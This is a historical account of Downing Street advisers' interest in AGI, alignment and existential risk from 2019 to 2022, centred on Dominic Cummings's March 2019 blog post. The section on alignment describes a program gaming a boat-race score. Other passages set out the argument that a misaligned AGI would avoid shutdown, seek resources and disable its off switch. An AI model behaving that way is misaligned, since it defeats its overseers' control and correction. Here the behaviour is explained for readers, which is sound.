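# Downing Street advisers' interest in AGI and frontier science, 2019–2021

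## Who were the Downing Street advisers, and what do AGI and existential risk mean?

Between July 2019 and 2021 a small group of advisers to Boris Johnson, then the British prime minister, took an interest in artificial general intelligence (AGI), a kind of AI that did not yet exist and few politicians discussed. Dominic Cummings, the most senior of them, had written about its dangers before he entered government. In office he and his colleagues hired scientists and data specialists, and pressed for a research agency modelled on ARPA, the American defence agency whose 1960s computing programme led to the internet. In September 2021, after Cummings had left, the government said in its National AI Strategy that it took the long-term risk of AGI seriously.

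It is hard to establish how much the advisers had to do with that declaration, or whether their interest outlasted them. Much of the evidence is their own later testimony, and the written record is so incomplete that a lack of documents proves little either way. The fullest accounts are the statements they gave in 2023 to the public inquiry into the covid pandemic. In *Statement of Evidence to Covid Inquiry*, Cummings (2023) warned that years of public argument had put "layers" over his original memories. He also recalled that the discussions that mattered often took place outside formal meetings and left a trace in an email or WhatsApp message, if at all. *First Witness Statement of Ben Warner* (2023), by his colleague, reports a gap in Warner's surviving Downing Street emails from 30 September to 16 November 2020, which includes Cummings's last six weeks in the building.

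### Number 10, the Policy Unit and special advisers

"Number 10" means the prime minister's office at 10 Downing Street, including its advisers and officials. The office is small. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, explains in *Working with Number 10*, its guide for new ministers, that the office has to work mainly through the larger departments, which have the staff and money to develop and carry out policy.

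Harold Wilson, the Labour prime minister, set up the Policy Unit in March 1974 to make up for this weakness. Ministers had whole departments to advise them and the prime minister did not, a gap his cabinet secretary called "the hole in the centre", according to Clement's *Filling ‘the hole in the centre’* (2024). Wilson wanted the unit to be his eyes and ears in Whitehall, and its first head recruited from outside the civil service, partly from universities. Every prime minister since has kept it. It remains small, with fewer than thirty people, according to PoliticsHome (2024). Warner recalled that each policy area usually had two advisers, an official and a special adviser.

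A special adviser, or "spad", is a temporary political appointee who advises a minister. The minister chooses the adviser, and the prime minister approves the appointment. Spads are formally civil servants, but the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 exempts them from the duties of objectivity and impartiality that bind other civil servants. The Act also bars them from authorising public spending and from managing any civil servants except other spads. According to the Institute for Government's *Special adviser appointments and the constitution*, they can pass on their minister's priorities, ask officials for data and analysis, hold meetings, and comment on the advice that officials are preparing, but they may not suppress it. A spad's appointment ends when the minister leaves the post.

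### The four main advisers

Dominic Cummings had been a special adviser at the Department for Education and later directed Vote Leave, the official campaign for Britain to leave the European Union in the 2016 referendum. He started in Number 10 on 24 July 2019, the day Johnson became prime minister, and left on 13 November 2020. By his own account, he had planned to work until 18 December and then take up a new, possibly part-time role, but the arrangement with Johnson collapsed, and he did nothing more in the job apart from giving officials some informal help.

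Munira Mirza ran the Policy Unit from the same day in July until 3 February 2022. A sociologist by training, she had been Johnson's deputy for culture and education when he was mayor of London, and she helped write the Conservative manifesto for the December 2019 election. She described the team in *Witness Statement of Munira Mirza* (2023) as split about equally between civil servants and special advisers.

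Ben Warner, a physicist turned data scientist, joined on 13 December 2019, the day after that election, and stayed until 18 May 2021. He had worked at Faculty, an AI company his brother Marc co-founded, and had been a data science consultant to Vote Leave. He was not a member of any political party. Warner recalled that Cummings made him a special adviser mainly because that was the quickest way to get anyone in. Civil servants noticed that the arrangement was unusual, and in February 2020 they tried unsuccessfully to move him to a different kind of contract.

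James Phillips, a neuroscientist who had finished his doctorate a few months earlier, was special adviser on science and technology from April 2020 to September 2022. Research Professional News gives those dates in *James Phillips says funding agency must be protected from Treasury ‘meddling’*. Cummings dated his recruitment to March 2020. Speaking after the 2024 general election in Statecraft's *How to Build the British ARPA*, Phillips said he started on 15 April, later than planned, because the government's personnel systems had more or less stopped working in the first lockdown. He was in the Policy Unit, under Mirza, and worked closely with Cummings. He believed he was the first to hold the unit's science and technology brief.

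### Where an adviser's power came from

Mirza called Cummings the "de facto Chief of Staff" and recalled that he was understood to have to be broadly happy with any new policy. Cummings rejected the title. He told the inquiry that no officials reported to him and that he couldn't hire or fire them. He said he could only make requests, and their force depended on how much influence people thought he had with Johnson. He also said he had been more powerful in 2019 than at any time after the election, except for about two months in the spring of 2020.

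Cummings had a reason to play down his power before an inquiry into who was responsible for what, but events in early 2020 support his account. He tried very hard to cancel HS2, a high-speed railway on which the Treasury expected to spend £35–40 billion over the next few years, because he wanted the money for science, defence and other projects. Warner spent much of January checking the analysis that went to the prime minister, but Johnson approved the line on 11 February. Cummings also recalled that Johnson twice agreed to reorganise Number 10's rooms and teams, then dropped the plan each time. Mirza's description and Cummings's own are consistent if Cummings could block most things inside the building but could start only those that Johnson would keep supporting.

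Johnson's support did not guarantee funding. The Treasury, the finance ministry under the chancellor of the exchequer, sets how much each department may spend and on what. It can also steer policy by changing a budget, as the Bureau of Investigative Journalism noted in *How Dominic Cummings wasted the greatest opportunity of his life* (2020). The Institute for Government (2024) accepted in a report on the Treasury that a finance ministry needs the power to "say no". But in *A dominant Treasury is causing problems for government*, the release accompanying the report, the institute argued that Number 10 was so weak by comparison that the Treasury had come to own the whole government's strategy. It also argued that the Treasury's short budgeting horizons created a bias against transformative proposals. A new kind of research agency, with results perhaps decades away, was such a proposal.

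Johnson's team tried to change the balance between Number 10 and the Treasury in February 2020. Mayes, Shankleman and Hutton (2020) report in *On Day 13 in post-Brexit Britain, Boris Johnson loses his finance chief* that the prime minister told the chancellor, Sajid Javid, to fire all five of his most senior aides, and that Javid resigned instead. Special advisers in Number 10 and the Treasury were then told to work as a single team. Thomas, in *The reshuffle demonstrates the PM’s power*, judged at the time that this strengthened Number 10 for the moment, but that it would be unwise to bet on the Treasury losing its dominance. Cummings later said that the joint team worked very well and ended immediately after he left. Phillips, who stayed on for almost two more years, remembered more friction between Number 10 and the Treasury than between political advisers and civil servants.

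### AGI, alignment and existential risk

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Narrow AI does one kind of task. A chess program, for example, may beat the world champion but be unable to write a letter. An AGI could, for instance, learn enough tax law to advise a company and then design a vaccine, without its makers having to build a new program for the second job. Researchers disagree about which tasks should count and how to tell whether a system qualifies as AGI.

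The alignment problem is how to make sure that a highly capable AI pursues the goals its makers intend. This is hard partly because programmers cannot give a machine their intentions directly. They give it something measurable, such as a score to maximise, and the machine may raise the score in a way nobody wanted. In a harmless case in 2016, researchers at OpenAI, an American AI laboratory, trained a program to play a boat-racing video game. They rewarded it for points because they assumed that a high score would go with winning. The program found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, hitting the same few targets as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, but the program scored higher than human players usually did.

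An existential risk is a risk that humanity will go extinct or have its prospects permanently ruined. An asteroid impact big enough to stop farming everywhere for years would be an example. The covid pandemic killed millions of people but was not an existential risk, because the world could recover from it.

The worry about AI combines the three ideas. Suppose an AGI has a goal slightly different from the one its makers intended. Whatever the goal, the system is more likely to reach it if it stays switched on and controls more money and computing power. A capable enough system would therefore tend to avoid being switched off and to seek more of these resources, and people would be in its way. The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro had made this argument for years, and Cummings put a passage of his at the top of *On the referendum #31*, a blog post of March 2019. Some critics thought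 AGI was too remote to be worth worrying about. Andrew Ng, a well-known machine-learning researcher, had compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Others doubted that real systems would pursue goals so single-mindedly, or thought engineers would find and fix such faults as they went along, as they do with other machines.

### The state of AI in 2019 and 2020

When Cummings wrote that post, the most striking results in AI came from systems that could each do nothing but play a particular game. DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google, had built AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, given only the rules. Within hours or days it surpassed the strongest existing programs. The same method worked for all three games, but DeepMind had to train a separate copy for each. In January 2019 DeepMind showed that its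 AlphaStar system had beaten professional players at StarCraft II, a war game in which each side sees only part of the map, and by October AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of the game's active players. In April 2019 OpenAI's system for Dota 2, a game for teams of five, defeated the reigning world champions after the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice, in a version limited to 17 of the game's hundred or more characters.

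Language models turned out to be the more general line of work. A language model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of plausible prose, but held back the full version until November for fear of misuse. GPT-3, which followed in May 2020, was about a hundred times larger. Given a few examples of a task, such as translating a sentence or answering a quiz question, it could often do the task without further training. It also made things up and failed at simple reasoning. It was the best evidence so far that one system might learn many kinds of work, and it arrived when Number 10 was busy with the pandemic. As of late 2026, general-purpose models often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved some of the most famous open problems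 in mathematics.

AGI was marginal in British politics at the time. Government policy on AI consisted mainly of the AI Sector Deal of 2018, a package of nearly £1 billion for research, skills and business. While at Faculty, Warner had helped to write the official guide to using AI in the public sector, which covered narrow tools for public services. He recalled that when he reached Number 10 in December 2019, nobody there specialised in science, data or technology, though some officials handled policy on those subjects. Warner had come to fill that gap and may have overstated it, but Cummings said much the same of the Treasury and the Cabinet Office. Senior figures have since taken up the subject of AGI. In a commentary for RUSI, a defence think tank in London, a former defence secretary compared the danger of superintelligent AI to that of nuclear war.

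### Timeline, March 2019 to September 2022

Cummings left ten months before the National AI Strategy came out, and Warner left four months before it. The other two advisers, Mirza and Phillips, were still in post when it came out.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2019 | Cummings publishes his blog post on AI, procurement and AGI safety |
| 24 July 2019 | Johnson becomes prime minister; Cummings and Mirza start in Number 10 |
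| 12–13 December 2019 | The Conservatives win a general election; Warner joins Number 10 |
| 2 January 2020 | Cummings advertises on his blog for data scientists and other unusual recruits |
| 13 February 2020 | Javid resigns as chancellor |
| 23 March 2020 | The first covid lockdown begins |
| 15 April 2020 | Phillips starts in Number 10 |
| May 2020 | OpenAI announces GPT-3 |
| 13 November 2020 | Cummings leaves |
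| January 2021 | The AI Council, an independent committee that advised the government, publishes its AI Roadmap |
| February 2021 | The government announces the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), its version of ARPA |
| 18 May 2021 | Warner leaves |
| 22 September 2021 | The government publishes the National AI Strategy |
| 3 February 2022 | Mirza leaves |
| 24 February 2022 | The Act that creates ARIA becomes law |
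| September 2022 | Johnson leaves office, and Phillips's appointment ends |

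## What had Dominic Cummings argued about AGI before he entered government?

Cummings gave his fullest account of AGI in *On the referendum #31*, a blog post he published on 1 March 2019, less than five months before he entered Number 10. Most of the post is about how governments run large projects and buy weapons. He discussed AGI near the end, as the case in which bad management could do the most harm. He described himself as "extremely non-expert but interested" and relied heavily on long quotations from people who knew more.

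### Earlier writing on science and government

Cummings had been working towards the subject since 2013, when he was an adviser at the Department for Education and wrote a book-length essay on how to educate future leaders. He thought that politics rewarded people who were good with words and at dominating others, but that the problems they faced required mathematics and experience of running complex organisations. He wanted specialist education for the cleverest children, and leaders who could connect ideas across the sciences. The Dublin Review of Books' *A Modern Utopian* (2020), a critical essay on his ideas, counts about 77 references to algorithms in the 2013 essay. According to the reviewer, Cummings valued AI chiefly as a tool for government to model the effects of policies.

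By June 2017 Cummings was writing that Britain after Brexit should fund science better than any other country, and he imagined ringing Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, to offer a partnership on a permanent moon base. In a 2018 post on ARPA and Xerox PARC, the Californian laboratory that developed much of personal computing, he described the kind of research funding he later pressed for in office. He also posted links to AI papers and wrote about Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who works on cause and effect. Most recent progress in AI had come from deep learning, which trains large artificial neural networks on data. Pearl argued that such systems could not work out what would have happened if something had been different. Cummings had therefore come across a serious technical objection to the current methods before he wrote at length about where they might lead.

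### The argument of the March 2019 post

*On the referendum #31* starts with Project Maven, a crash programme that the US Department of Defense set up in 2017 to apply AI to drone video. One drone could produce many terabytes a day, and a team of analysts working round the clock could look at only a fraction of it. Maven's six founding members were not AI experts. They found specialists outside the defence industry, had people label more than 150,000 images, and tested each version with the analysts who would use it. Their first algorithms were in use against ISIS just over six months after the project began, whereas an ordinary defence purchase takes years. Cummings concluded that governments usually have the technology but lack the management to use it. His account of Maven relied on one enthusiastic article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, but he also gave older examples, such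 as Britain and France, which could both see by 1918 that tanks worked but failed over the next twenty years to think through how to use them.

Cummings wrote that the price of computation had fallen about tenfold every five years since the 1940s, and he expected another hundredfold improvement by 2030. OpenAI had found that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs, in which a system learns from data, had doubled every 3.5 months since 2012 and grown 300,000-fold in all. At the traditional pace of improvement in computer chips, it would have grown twelvefold. Cummings expected neural networks to keep beating people at narrowly defined tasks, and the definitions to "widen unpredictably".

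The experts Cummings followed disagreed by decades about when AGI would arrive. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had put the chance of human-level AI at 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. Cummings contrasted this with the view of two unnamed physicists, whom he counted among the cleverest people he had ever spoken to. They thought AGI would probably need dozens of Nobel-worthy ideas, and would bet on 50 to 80 years rather than 20. They expected the excitement over neural networks to fade, as earlier enthusiasms in science had.

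Cummings also quoted Legg as saying that human extinction "will probably occur". This gives a misleading impression of Legg's view. The words come from a 2011 interview, in which Legg began the sentence with "Eventually" and went on to distinguish extinction soon after human-level AI from extinction within a million years. He gave no real estimate of the chance of extinction soon after human-level AI, saying it was maybe 5%, maybe 50%.

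Cummings argued from the disagreement without taking a side, using two examples borrowed from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who had worked on the alignment problem for many years. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% sure that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw one. If the best people in a field cannot tell a 1% chance from a 20% chance, Cummings reasoned, governments should put more into safety before the question is settled. This is a reasonable argument for a layman, because it does not require him to judge the science. But in both examples the advance came sooner than an expert expected. The physicists had pointed to advances that came later than expected, which would be poor support for urgency.

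The prospect of a race between America and China made the uncertainty more dangerous. China's government had announced in July 2017 that it aimed to catch up with America in AI by 2020 and lead the world by 2030. Cummings, following the investor Ian Hogarth, thought a big enough lead might bring more wealth, better science and stronger armed forces, and so keep growing until nobody could catch up. Nobody would know beforehand how close they were. He wrote that somebody with $100 billion to spend on hardware might believe it was enough to take over the world, and might be right. He dismissed Europe as barely relevant and complained that Britain had let Google buy DeepMind "for trivial money", though he saw a possible advantage in having AI researchers, financiers and politicians all in London.

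### Secrecy, openness and the first try

Cummings used nuclear weapons to show how governments handle a technology that can kill most people. He described missile sites with poor security and a 2013 study in which the Pentagon's own science board found its systems open to cyberattack. False alarms, including one set off by a bear, had several times brought the world close to nuclear war. During another, an American national security adviser was considering what counterattack to recommend when he learned that the warning was an error. In the March 2019 post, Cummings asked why anyone would think people at the top had anything else under control if they did not take this seriously.

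Cummings was willing to bet that at least China and Russia had already hacked DeepMind and its rivals, so he thought it safest to assume that any dangerous breakthrough would leak almost immediately to the sort of people who spy for intelligence agencies. Since AI laboratories could not rely on secrecy, he considered openness instead. The internet's security protocols are public so that outsiders can attack them, find faults and get them fixed. The geneticists George Church and Kevin Esvelt wanted to open up their own field for a similar reason. They argued that small teams working in secret cannot foresee all the consequences of their experiments, and that people who could warn them don't know what the teams are working on.

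But openness of this kind depends on surviving one's mistakes. Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at Berkeley, had asked how people could guarantee that machines more intelligent than themselves would share humanity's interests. Some of his colleagues answered that people and robots would work in teams, and Russell replied that you cannot form a team with a robot that does not agree with your objectives. Yudkowsky said that with something cleverer than its makers, "you have to get it right on the first try," and described how hard even an off switch would be. The machine must not disable the switch or press it on its own initiative, and it must keep the switch in place if it rewrites its own program.

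Cummings saw that the two lines of thought conflict. A closed project will probably leak, while an open one learns by trial and error, which is no use if the first error is fatal. "Are we snookered?!" he wrote. He had no answer, but wondered whether only an AGI could solve the alignment problem. He favoured caution in an easier, more immediate case, approving of OpenAI's decision a few weeks earlier to hold back the full version of GPT-2. He agreed with a comparison to newly found software flaws, which responsible researchers do not publish straight away. He also noted that a resourceful person could probably rebuild the model quite quickly for about $100,000, so the delay would be short.

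The post ends with what he called a hypothesis. Reducing the risks from nuclear weapons, biology and AI, along with the worst of climate change, would take several very large changes at about the same time, which ordinary politics would not produce. They would need "a weird alliance" of technical people and political renegades, with enough public support to surround the insiders who benefited from the existing system. Powerful people would have to learn a different way of getting things done. That might happen if some "freak individual/group" emerged, probably in a crisis, or if somebody found a way to change politicians' incentives. The world would also need a new institution with global reach and trust, and he thought the United Nations "worse than useless" for this purpose.

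Cummings did not say what powers the new institution should have, who would pay for it, or why America and China would submit to it in the middle of the race he had just described. He said he had a specific project in mind and would blog about it separately. He did not want to leave the matter to the experts because he thought they were naive about power. They assumed that a group of very clever people near the top of government was working on the gravest dangers, but in his experience no such group existed. He thought almost none of the few people who took AI safety seriously were in government.

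In June 2019, weeks before he entered Number 10, Cummings wrote about how a prime minister's team makes decisions. His post described "seeing rooms", which would surround decision-makers with live data and models they could test. It drew on Michael Nielsen, a physicist who writes about tools for thought, and Bret Victor, an American designer of computer interfaces. In March, he had written that the same management lessons applied to a "high performance team in Downing Street" and to a "Manhattan Project for safe AGI".

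### The $200 billion experiment

The most concrete forecast in *On the referendum #31* is about the cost of AI experiments, and Cummings took it from Ryan Carey's *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018). Carey asked how long the growth that OpenAI had measured could continue before it became unaffordable. Computing power per experiment was growing tenfold in slightly under a year, while the price of computation was falling tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey estimated that the largest experiment so far, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, had cost about $10 million.

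Carey based his spending limit on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, which he took to have cost about 1% of US GDP. In 2018 that share was $200 billion, or 20,000 times the cost of AlphaGo Zero. Reaching the limit would take 4.3 tenfold increases in cost. At 1.13 to 1.39 years per increase, that gives 4.9 to 6.0 years, the source of the "5-6 years" that Cummings quoted. Carey made a small error in the calculation, treating 0.97 years per tenfold increase as 0.97 increases per year. Correcting it gives 1.05 to 1.28 years per increase and a total of 4.5 to 5.5 years. Carey presented his estimate as an upper bound and said that the trend might stop sooner.

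Cummings thought 1% of GDP was too low a ceiling for spending on AGI. He had studied the memoir of General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, and found that the project was limited by theory, engineering and materials rather than money. Groves would have got more than 1% if he had needed it. Cummings thought US defence spending at the height of the Cold War was a better guide, so a reasonable upper bound might be at least five to eight times higher, or $1 trillion to $1.6 trillion. He expected politicians to find even more if they came to see how badly AGI could go.

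Carey's own notes offer some support for this, putting American spending on nuclear weapons at about 4.5% of GDP for several years after the war. But a defence budget pays for an army, a navy and an air force, and Carey was asking about a single experiment. Raising the ceiling eightfold would also extend the trend by only about a year, because costs would rise by that much in about a year at the growth rate Cummings had quoted. Cummings also did not consider that politicians who feared AGI might destroy everything could decide to slow it down instead of paying for more of it.

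### What the largest training runs have cost since

The trend stopped holding almost as soon as Cummings had quoted it. A 2021 analysis, *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, found that the size of the largest training runs doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. GPT-3 may have cost between $5 million and $12 million to train, roughly what Carey had estimated for AlphaGo Zero. If Carey's trend had continued, the largest run of May 2020 would have cost at least $200 million.

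Costs rose steeply afterwards, but far less than forecast. By Carey's arithmetic, counting from July 2018, the $200 billion experiment would have come between the spring of 2023 and the summer of 2024. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, cost $490 million to train, about a four-hundredth of that. Costs took seven years to rise from $10 million to $490 million, a tenfold increase roughly every four years. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch's estimates up to July 2026, and the most expensive run is still in the hundreds of millions of dollars. The estimates are uncertain and leave out many models.

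The gap narrows if an experiment is defined more broadly. Carey's $10 million included preliminary runs, whereas the figure for Grok 4 covers training alone. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, only about a tenth of it on the final training of models it released. But even the whole $5 billion, which paid for a year of work on many projects, is a fortieth of $200 billion. Growth has also picked up. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year. If costs rose at that pace from Grok 4 onwards, a $200 billion run would arrive in about 2030.

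Cummings was more accurate about total spending, and was right that a country might devote more than 1% of GDP to AI. The investment firm Apollo, in *How Much Is $646 Billion?*, expected the largest cloud computing companies to spend about $646 billion on capital projects in 2026, or about 2% of US GDP. According to the economics newsletter Apricitas, the AI boom takes a far larger share of the economy than the Manhattan Project or the moon landings did. Cummings had expected the largest sums to come from governments that feared each other, although he mentioned that people in Silicon Valley were also working out budgets. Instead, companies made most of the investment, in the hope of profit. The money pays for training and for data centres that serve customers for years.

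He also passed on Carey's estimate of when a single experiment would use as much computation as simulating a human brain for eighteen years. This proved more accurate than the estimate about money. Using a mid-range figure for the brain, the simulation would take about 6 × 10²⁶ operations, which the trend would have reached around the start of 2022. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶, so the milestone came within reach about three and a half years late. Carey had added that such a machine would match an adult only if it learned as efficiently as a person does. Cummings left that condition out of his summary, although he did warn that the figure for the brain might be too low by a factor of a thousand or more.

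### The altered post on laboratory leaks

On 4 March 2019, three days after the AGI post, Cummings published a post about accidents in high-security biological laboratories. He had already raised the subject as part of the same argument in *On the referendum #31*, where he mentioned research on potential pandemic viruses next to his examples of nuclear accidents and called the laboratories that do it "extremely dangerous".

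The post became notorious a year later. At a press conference on 25 May 2020, held to defend journeys he had made during the first lockdown, Cummings said in passing that he had written in 2019 about "the possible threat of coronaviruses and the urgent need for planning". People soon compared old copies of the blog and found that the laboratory post had not mentioned coronaviruses until a passage mentioning the SARS coronavirus was added between 8 and 15 April 2020. Full Fact's *A 2019 Dominic Cummings blog post was recently edited* confirmed this. The New Statesman (2020) used the site's index to time the edit at 20:55 on 14 April, the day Cummings returned to work in Downing Street, according to The Independent's *Coronavirus*. That article also reported a search of the blog by the PA news agency, which found the word "pandemic" fifteen times, but neither "coronavirus" nor "Sars" in anything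 he had published online before 2020.

An unnamed Number 10 source acknowledged the edit to the BBC's Faisal Islam, but said that the original post had linked to the article the new passage came from, and that this article discussed coronaviruses. Full Fact noted that the older version did quote from the same article. Cummings deserves credit for warning in 2019 that a laboratory accident could start a pandemic, but the claim of 25 May went too far. The added passage is also about laboratory accidents, including one in China that led to a death from SARS in 2004, and contains nothing about planning for an outbreak.

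After this episode, historians cannot safely rely on the live version of the blog as evidence of what Cummings thought before he took office. They need dated copies or some other check. The comments on the AGI post provide one. A reader objected there to the comparison between AGI and the Manhattan Project, and the objection appears above an automatic notice that the laboratory post had linked to the page. If the comments are in order of arrival, as they normally are on such blogs, the comparison was in the post within days of its publication. Checked in this way, the blog is better evidence of his views in 2019 than anything he said about them after he left government.

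### What was his own, and what critics made of it

Little of the technical argument in the March 2019 post was new. Cummings took the computing trend from OpenAI, the costs from Carey, and the account of alignment from Russell, Yudkowsky and Steve Omohundro, whom he credited. His own contribution was mostly about institutions, where he had some experience. He argued that a frightened government would not stop at 1% of GDP, that laboratories would leak, and that nobody near the top of politics had a reason to care.

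These ideas are less consistent than he suggested. The projects he most admired as examples of management, such as the Manhattan Project and America's secret aircraft programmes, were closed, fast and free of normal oversight. But on security, he argued that closed systems fail. Soviet spies had infiltrated the Manhattan Project and passed on the design of the bomb. A "Manhattan Project for safe AGI" would have the same weakness, and Cummings did not say how he would deal with it.

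A reviewer in the Dublin Review of Books criticised Cummings's faith in science more generally, calling scientific thinking his "magic bullet" and saying that his version of it sometimes looked like "magical thinking". Economists such as Friedrich Hayek had argued that no planner could understand a modern economy well enough to direct it. The reviewer thought Cummings was so dazzled by algorithms that he believed governments now could. The reviewer also compared his interest in IQ and inheritance with the eugenics of H. G. Wells, who dreamed of a world state run by a caste of superior administrators, and noted that Cummings, a critic of humanities graduates, had himself read history at Oxford.

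The criticism is aimed mainly at the 2013 essay and the posts on politics, and it fits them better than it fits the passages on AGI. In those passages, Cummings said that he could not judge between the experts and that he expected to be surprised. He made the mistakes of an enthusiastic reader, such as shortening a quotation until it sounded more alarming or repeating a forecast without its conditions.

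The reader who objected to the Manhattan Project comparison argued that physicists already knew the principles of the bomb when that project began, so more money and better organisation could speed it up, whereas nobody knew the principles of AGI. The same reader called deep learning a dead end because it needed more and more data to learn harder tasks. Deep learning has since advanced a great deal, largely through the heavy spending on existing methods that Cummings had thought might be enough. The point about unknown principles was still a good one, and it bore directly on Cummings's claim that money would not be the limit. Cummings replied at length, but only to the part of the comment that called the mathematician John von Neumann a monster for advocating a nuclear strike on the Soviet Union.

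## What did the advisers say and do about advanced AI while in office?

The advisers said almost nothing about AGI in public while in office. Cummings quoted Yudkowsky in his January 2020 advertisement for recruits, but the quotation was about why capable people stay out of government. Johnson did not mention AGI in a speech he gave about AI and other new technologies two months after he became prime minister. Almost all the evidence of what the advisers did in private comes from Cummings and Phillips, speaking in 2023 or later. By then ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, had made AI a major political subject, and having worried about it early reflected well on a person.

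### Johnson's speech to the United Nations

On 24 September 2019 Johnson spoke to the UN General Assembly in New York about technology, rather than the wars and treaties that prime ministers usually discuss there. Johnson (2019), in *PM speech to the UN General Assembly*, said that people had controlled earlier inventions such as the printing press and the steam engine, but that this was "not necessarily the case in the digital age". He was talking about data, though out of context the remark sounds like a warning about AGI. He imagined mattresses that monitor nightmares and a voice assistant that pretends to take orders while it watches its owner, with their records stored in a cloud that nobody controls. He asked whether machines alone should decide who gets a mortgage or an operation, and how anyone could plead with an algorithm. He also warned that governments could use messaging services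 to censor conversations as they happened, and said that some already did.

Johnson mentioned AI by name only when he asked what it would bring. He said it might mean robots that care for the old "or pink eyed terminators sent back from the future to cull the human race". This mention of human extinction was a joke about a film. He then asked whether synthetic biology would repair people's livers or put "terrifying limbless chickens" on their tables. He went on to reject "anti-scientific pessimism", which he associated with opponents of vaccination, and said he was profoundly optimistic.

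One of his proposals comes closer to the alignment problem. He wanted new technologies to reflect "our values by design", and said that their designers' values would shape the future of humanity. But the values he listed were freedom, openness, pluralism and privacy, and he assumed that engineers could build them in if they chose to, which the alignment problem puts in doubt. He proposed common global principles, more influence in the bodies that write technical standards, and a summit in London the following year. These measures suited surveillance and censorship, which took up most of the speech.

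The government's published text names no speechwriter. The jokes sound like Johnson, who studied classics at Oxford. He compared Brexit to the punishment of Prometheus, whose liver an eagle ate every day, and used the Greek term for the first person to invent something. Cummings may have suggested the subject, but little in the speech resembles his blog, and Johnson praised the UN's work, which Cummings had scorned six months earlier.

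The delegates laughed and looked baffled, according to Dawn's *Limbless chickens, killer robots* (2019). Earlier that day, the Supreme Court in London had ruled Johnson's suspension of Parliament unlawful. Anthony (2019), who covered the speech for the Associated Press, reported that Johnson was flying home within an hour of finishing it.

### The OpenAI T-shirt

A photograph from Cummings's first day in Number 10 shows him wearing a T-shirt with OpenAI's logo. *What does Dominic Cummings want?* (Leslie, 2019), written a week later, describes him leaning against a wall in the T-shirt and combat trousers while the cabinet secretary, in a suit, shakes hands with the new prime minister. Leslie took the clothes as a sign that Cummings was an outsider in Whitehall and meant to remain one. He also explained that OpenAI wanted to make AI a creative force and that some people feared it would be a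 destructive one. He then asked whether Cummings, who had proved that he could break things but not that he could build them, would be creative or destructive.

In March 2023 Cummings wrote in *Snippets 10*, a post on his newsletter, that he had got the shirt on a visit to OpenAI and wore it "to spark some reflection on the intersection of politics and technology". About six months later he gave a firmer explanation in *Dominic Cummings*, an interview with the American podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said he had wanted to make the point that people should be paying attention to AI, which in 2019 and 2020 had seemed "extremely eccentric".

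Both explanations fit what he had written on his blog that March. But he also had a habit of wearing T-shirts that showed his scientific interests. Times Higher Education's *Dominic Cummings’ science obsession* reported that soon after he started he wore one from Sci Foo, an invitation-only science conference he had attended in 2014. The OpenAI shirt is good evidence that he followed the company when few people in Westminster did. Dunn (2026), in *The silent coup*, a long article on AI in British government, describes OpenAI as largely unknown then, although Microsoft had announced a $1 billion investment in it two days before. Colleagues would have learned little about the risks of AGI from the logo unless they asked him about it.

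Other recollections suggest that concern about AI was considered "eccentric". Cummings wrote that he had never heard politicians mention AI alignment, and that in 2019 many supposed experts had told him to ignore what the AI laboratories were saying. Phillips said in *Should we fear AI?* (Phillips and Yudkowsky, 2023), a published conversation with Yudkowsky, that policy-makers found it hard to understand that they were dealing with something unpredictable, and that people often dismissed concerns about AI as eccentric. Phillips was a friendly witness, speaking after he had left office. But Johnson's joke about terminators at the time suggests that the prime minister, at least, did not regard human extinction by AI as a serious subject for a speech.

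### The intelligence agencies and the Ministry of Defence

Patel asked Cummings how much the intelligence agencies knew about the most important things, such as the training of new AI models. Cummings answered that Western agencies were extraordinarily good at stealing secrets but bad at choosing which ones to steal, and often poor at analysing them. He said there "just hasn't been a focus on AI". He thought that MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, and GCHQ, which intercepts electronic communications, could find out who ran the Chinese equivalent of OpenAI and where any secret data centre was. But he thought they would not do this unprompted, partly because the investigations after the Iraq war had made them cautious, and that politicians were not interested enough to ask them.

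Cummings had some basis for this judgement. In January 2023 he told his old friend, the American physicist Stephen Hsu, on Hsu's podcast that he had spent a lot of time in Number 10 reading intelligence reports. But even a senior adviser may not see everything the agencies are working on, and the agencies do not publish lists of their targets. In his answer to Patel, Cummings described what a prime minister could order the agencies to find out about Chinese AI, but he did not mention trying to get Johnson to order it.

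His arguments with the Ministry of Defence were more closely related to AI. He told Patel that in 2019 and 2020 people assured him Britain's next fighter aircraft, due in the 2040s, would still have a pilot, and cited secret studies of what drones would be unable to do. By his account, he replied that they should open up the studies and "see what OpenAI and DeepMind make of" them. It is unclear whether he said this at the time or added it in the retelling, and he did not claim that anyone had consulted either laboratory. Pilotless flight is a task for narrow AI, and the dispute was mainly about whether cheap drones would make expensive equipment obsolete.

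### The meetings on nuclear weapons and biosecurity

In March 2019 Cummings had put AI in the same group of dangers as nuclear weapons and biology. In his accounts of his time in office, he says more about the other two than about AI. He told Hsu that his team went into Number 10 partly to shake up the system so that it could deal with very big questions, and he gave pandemics and nuclear issues as examples.

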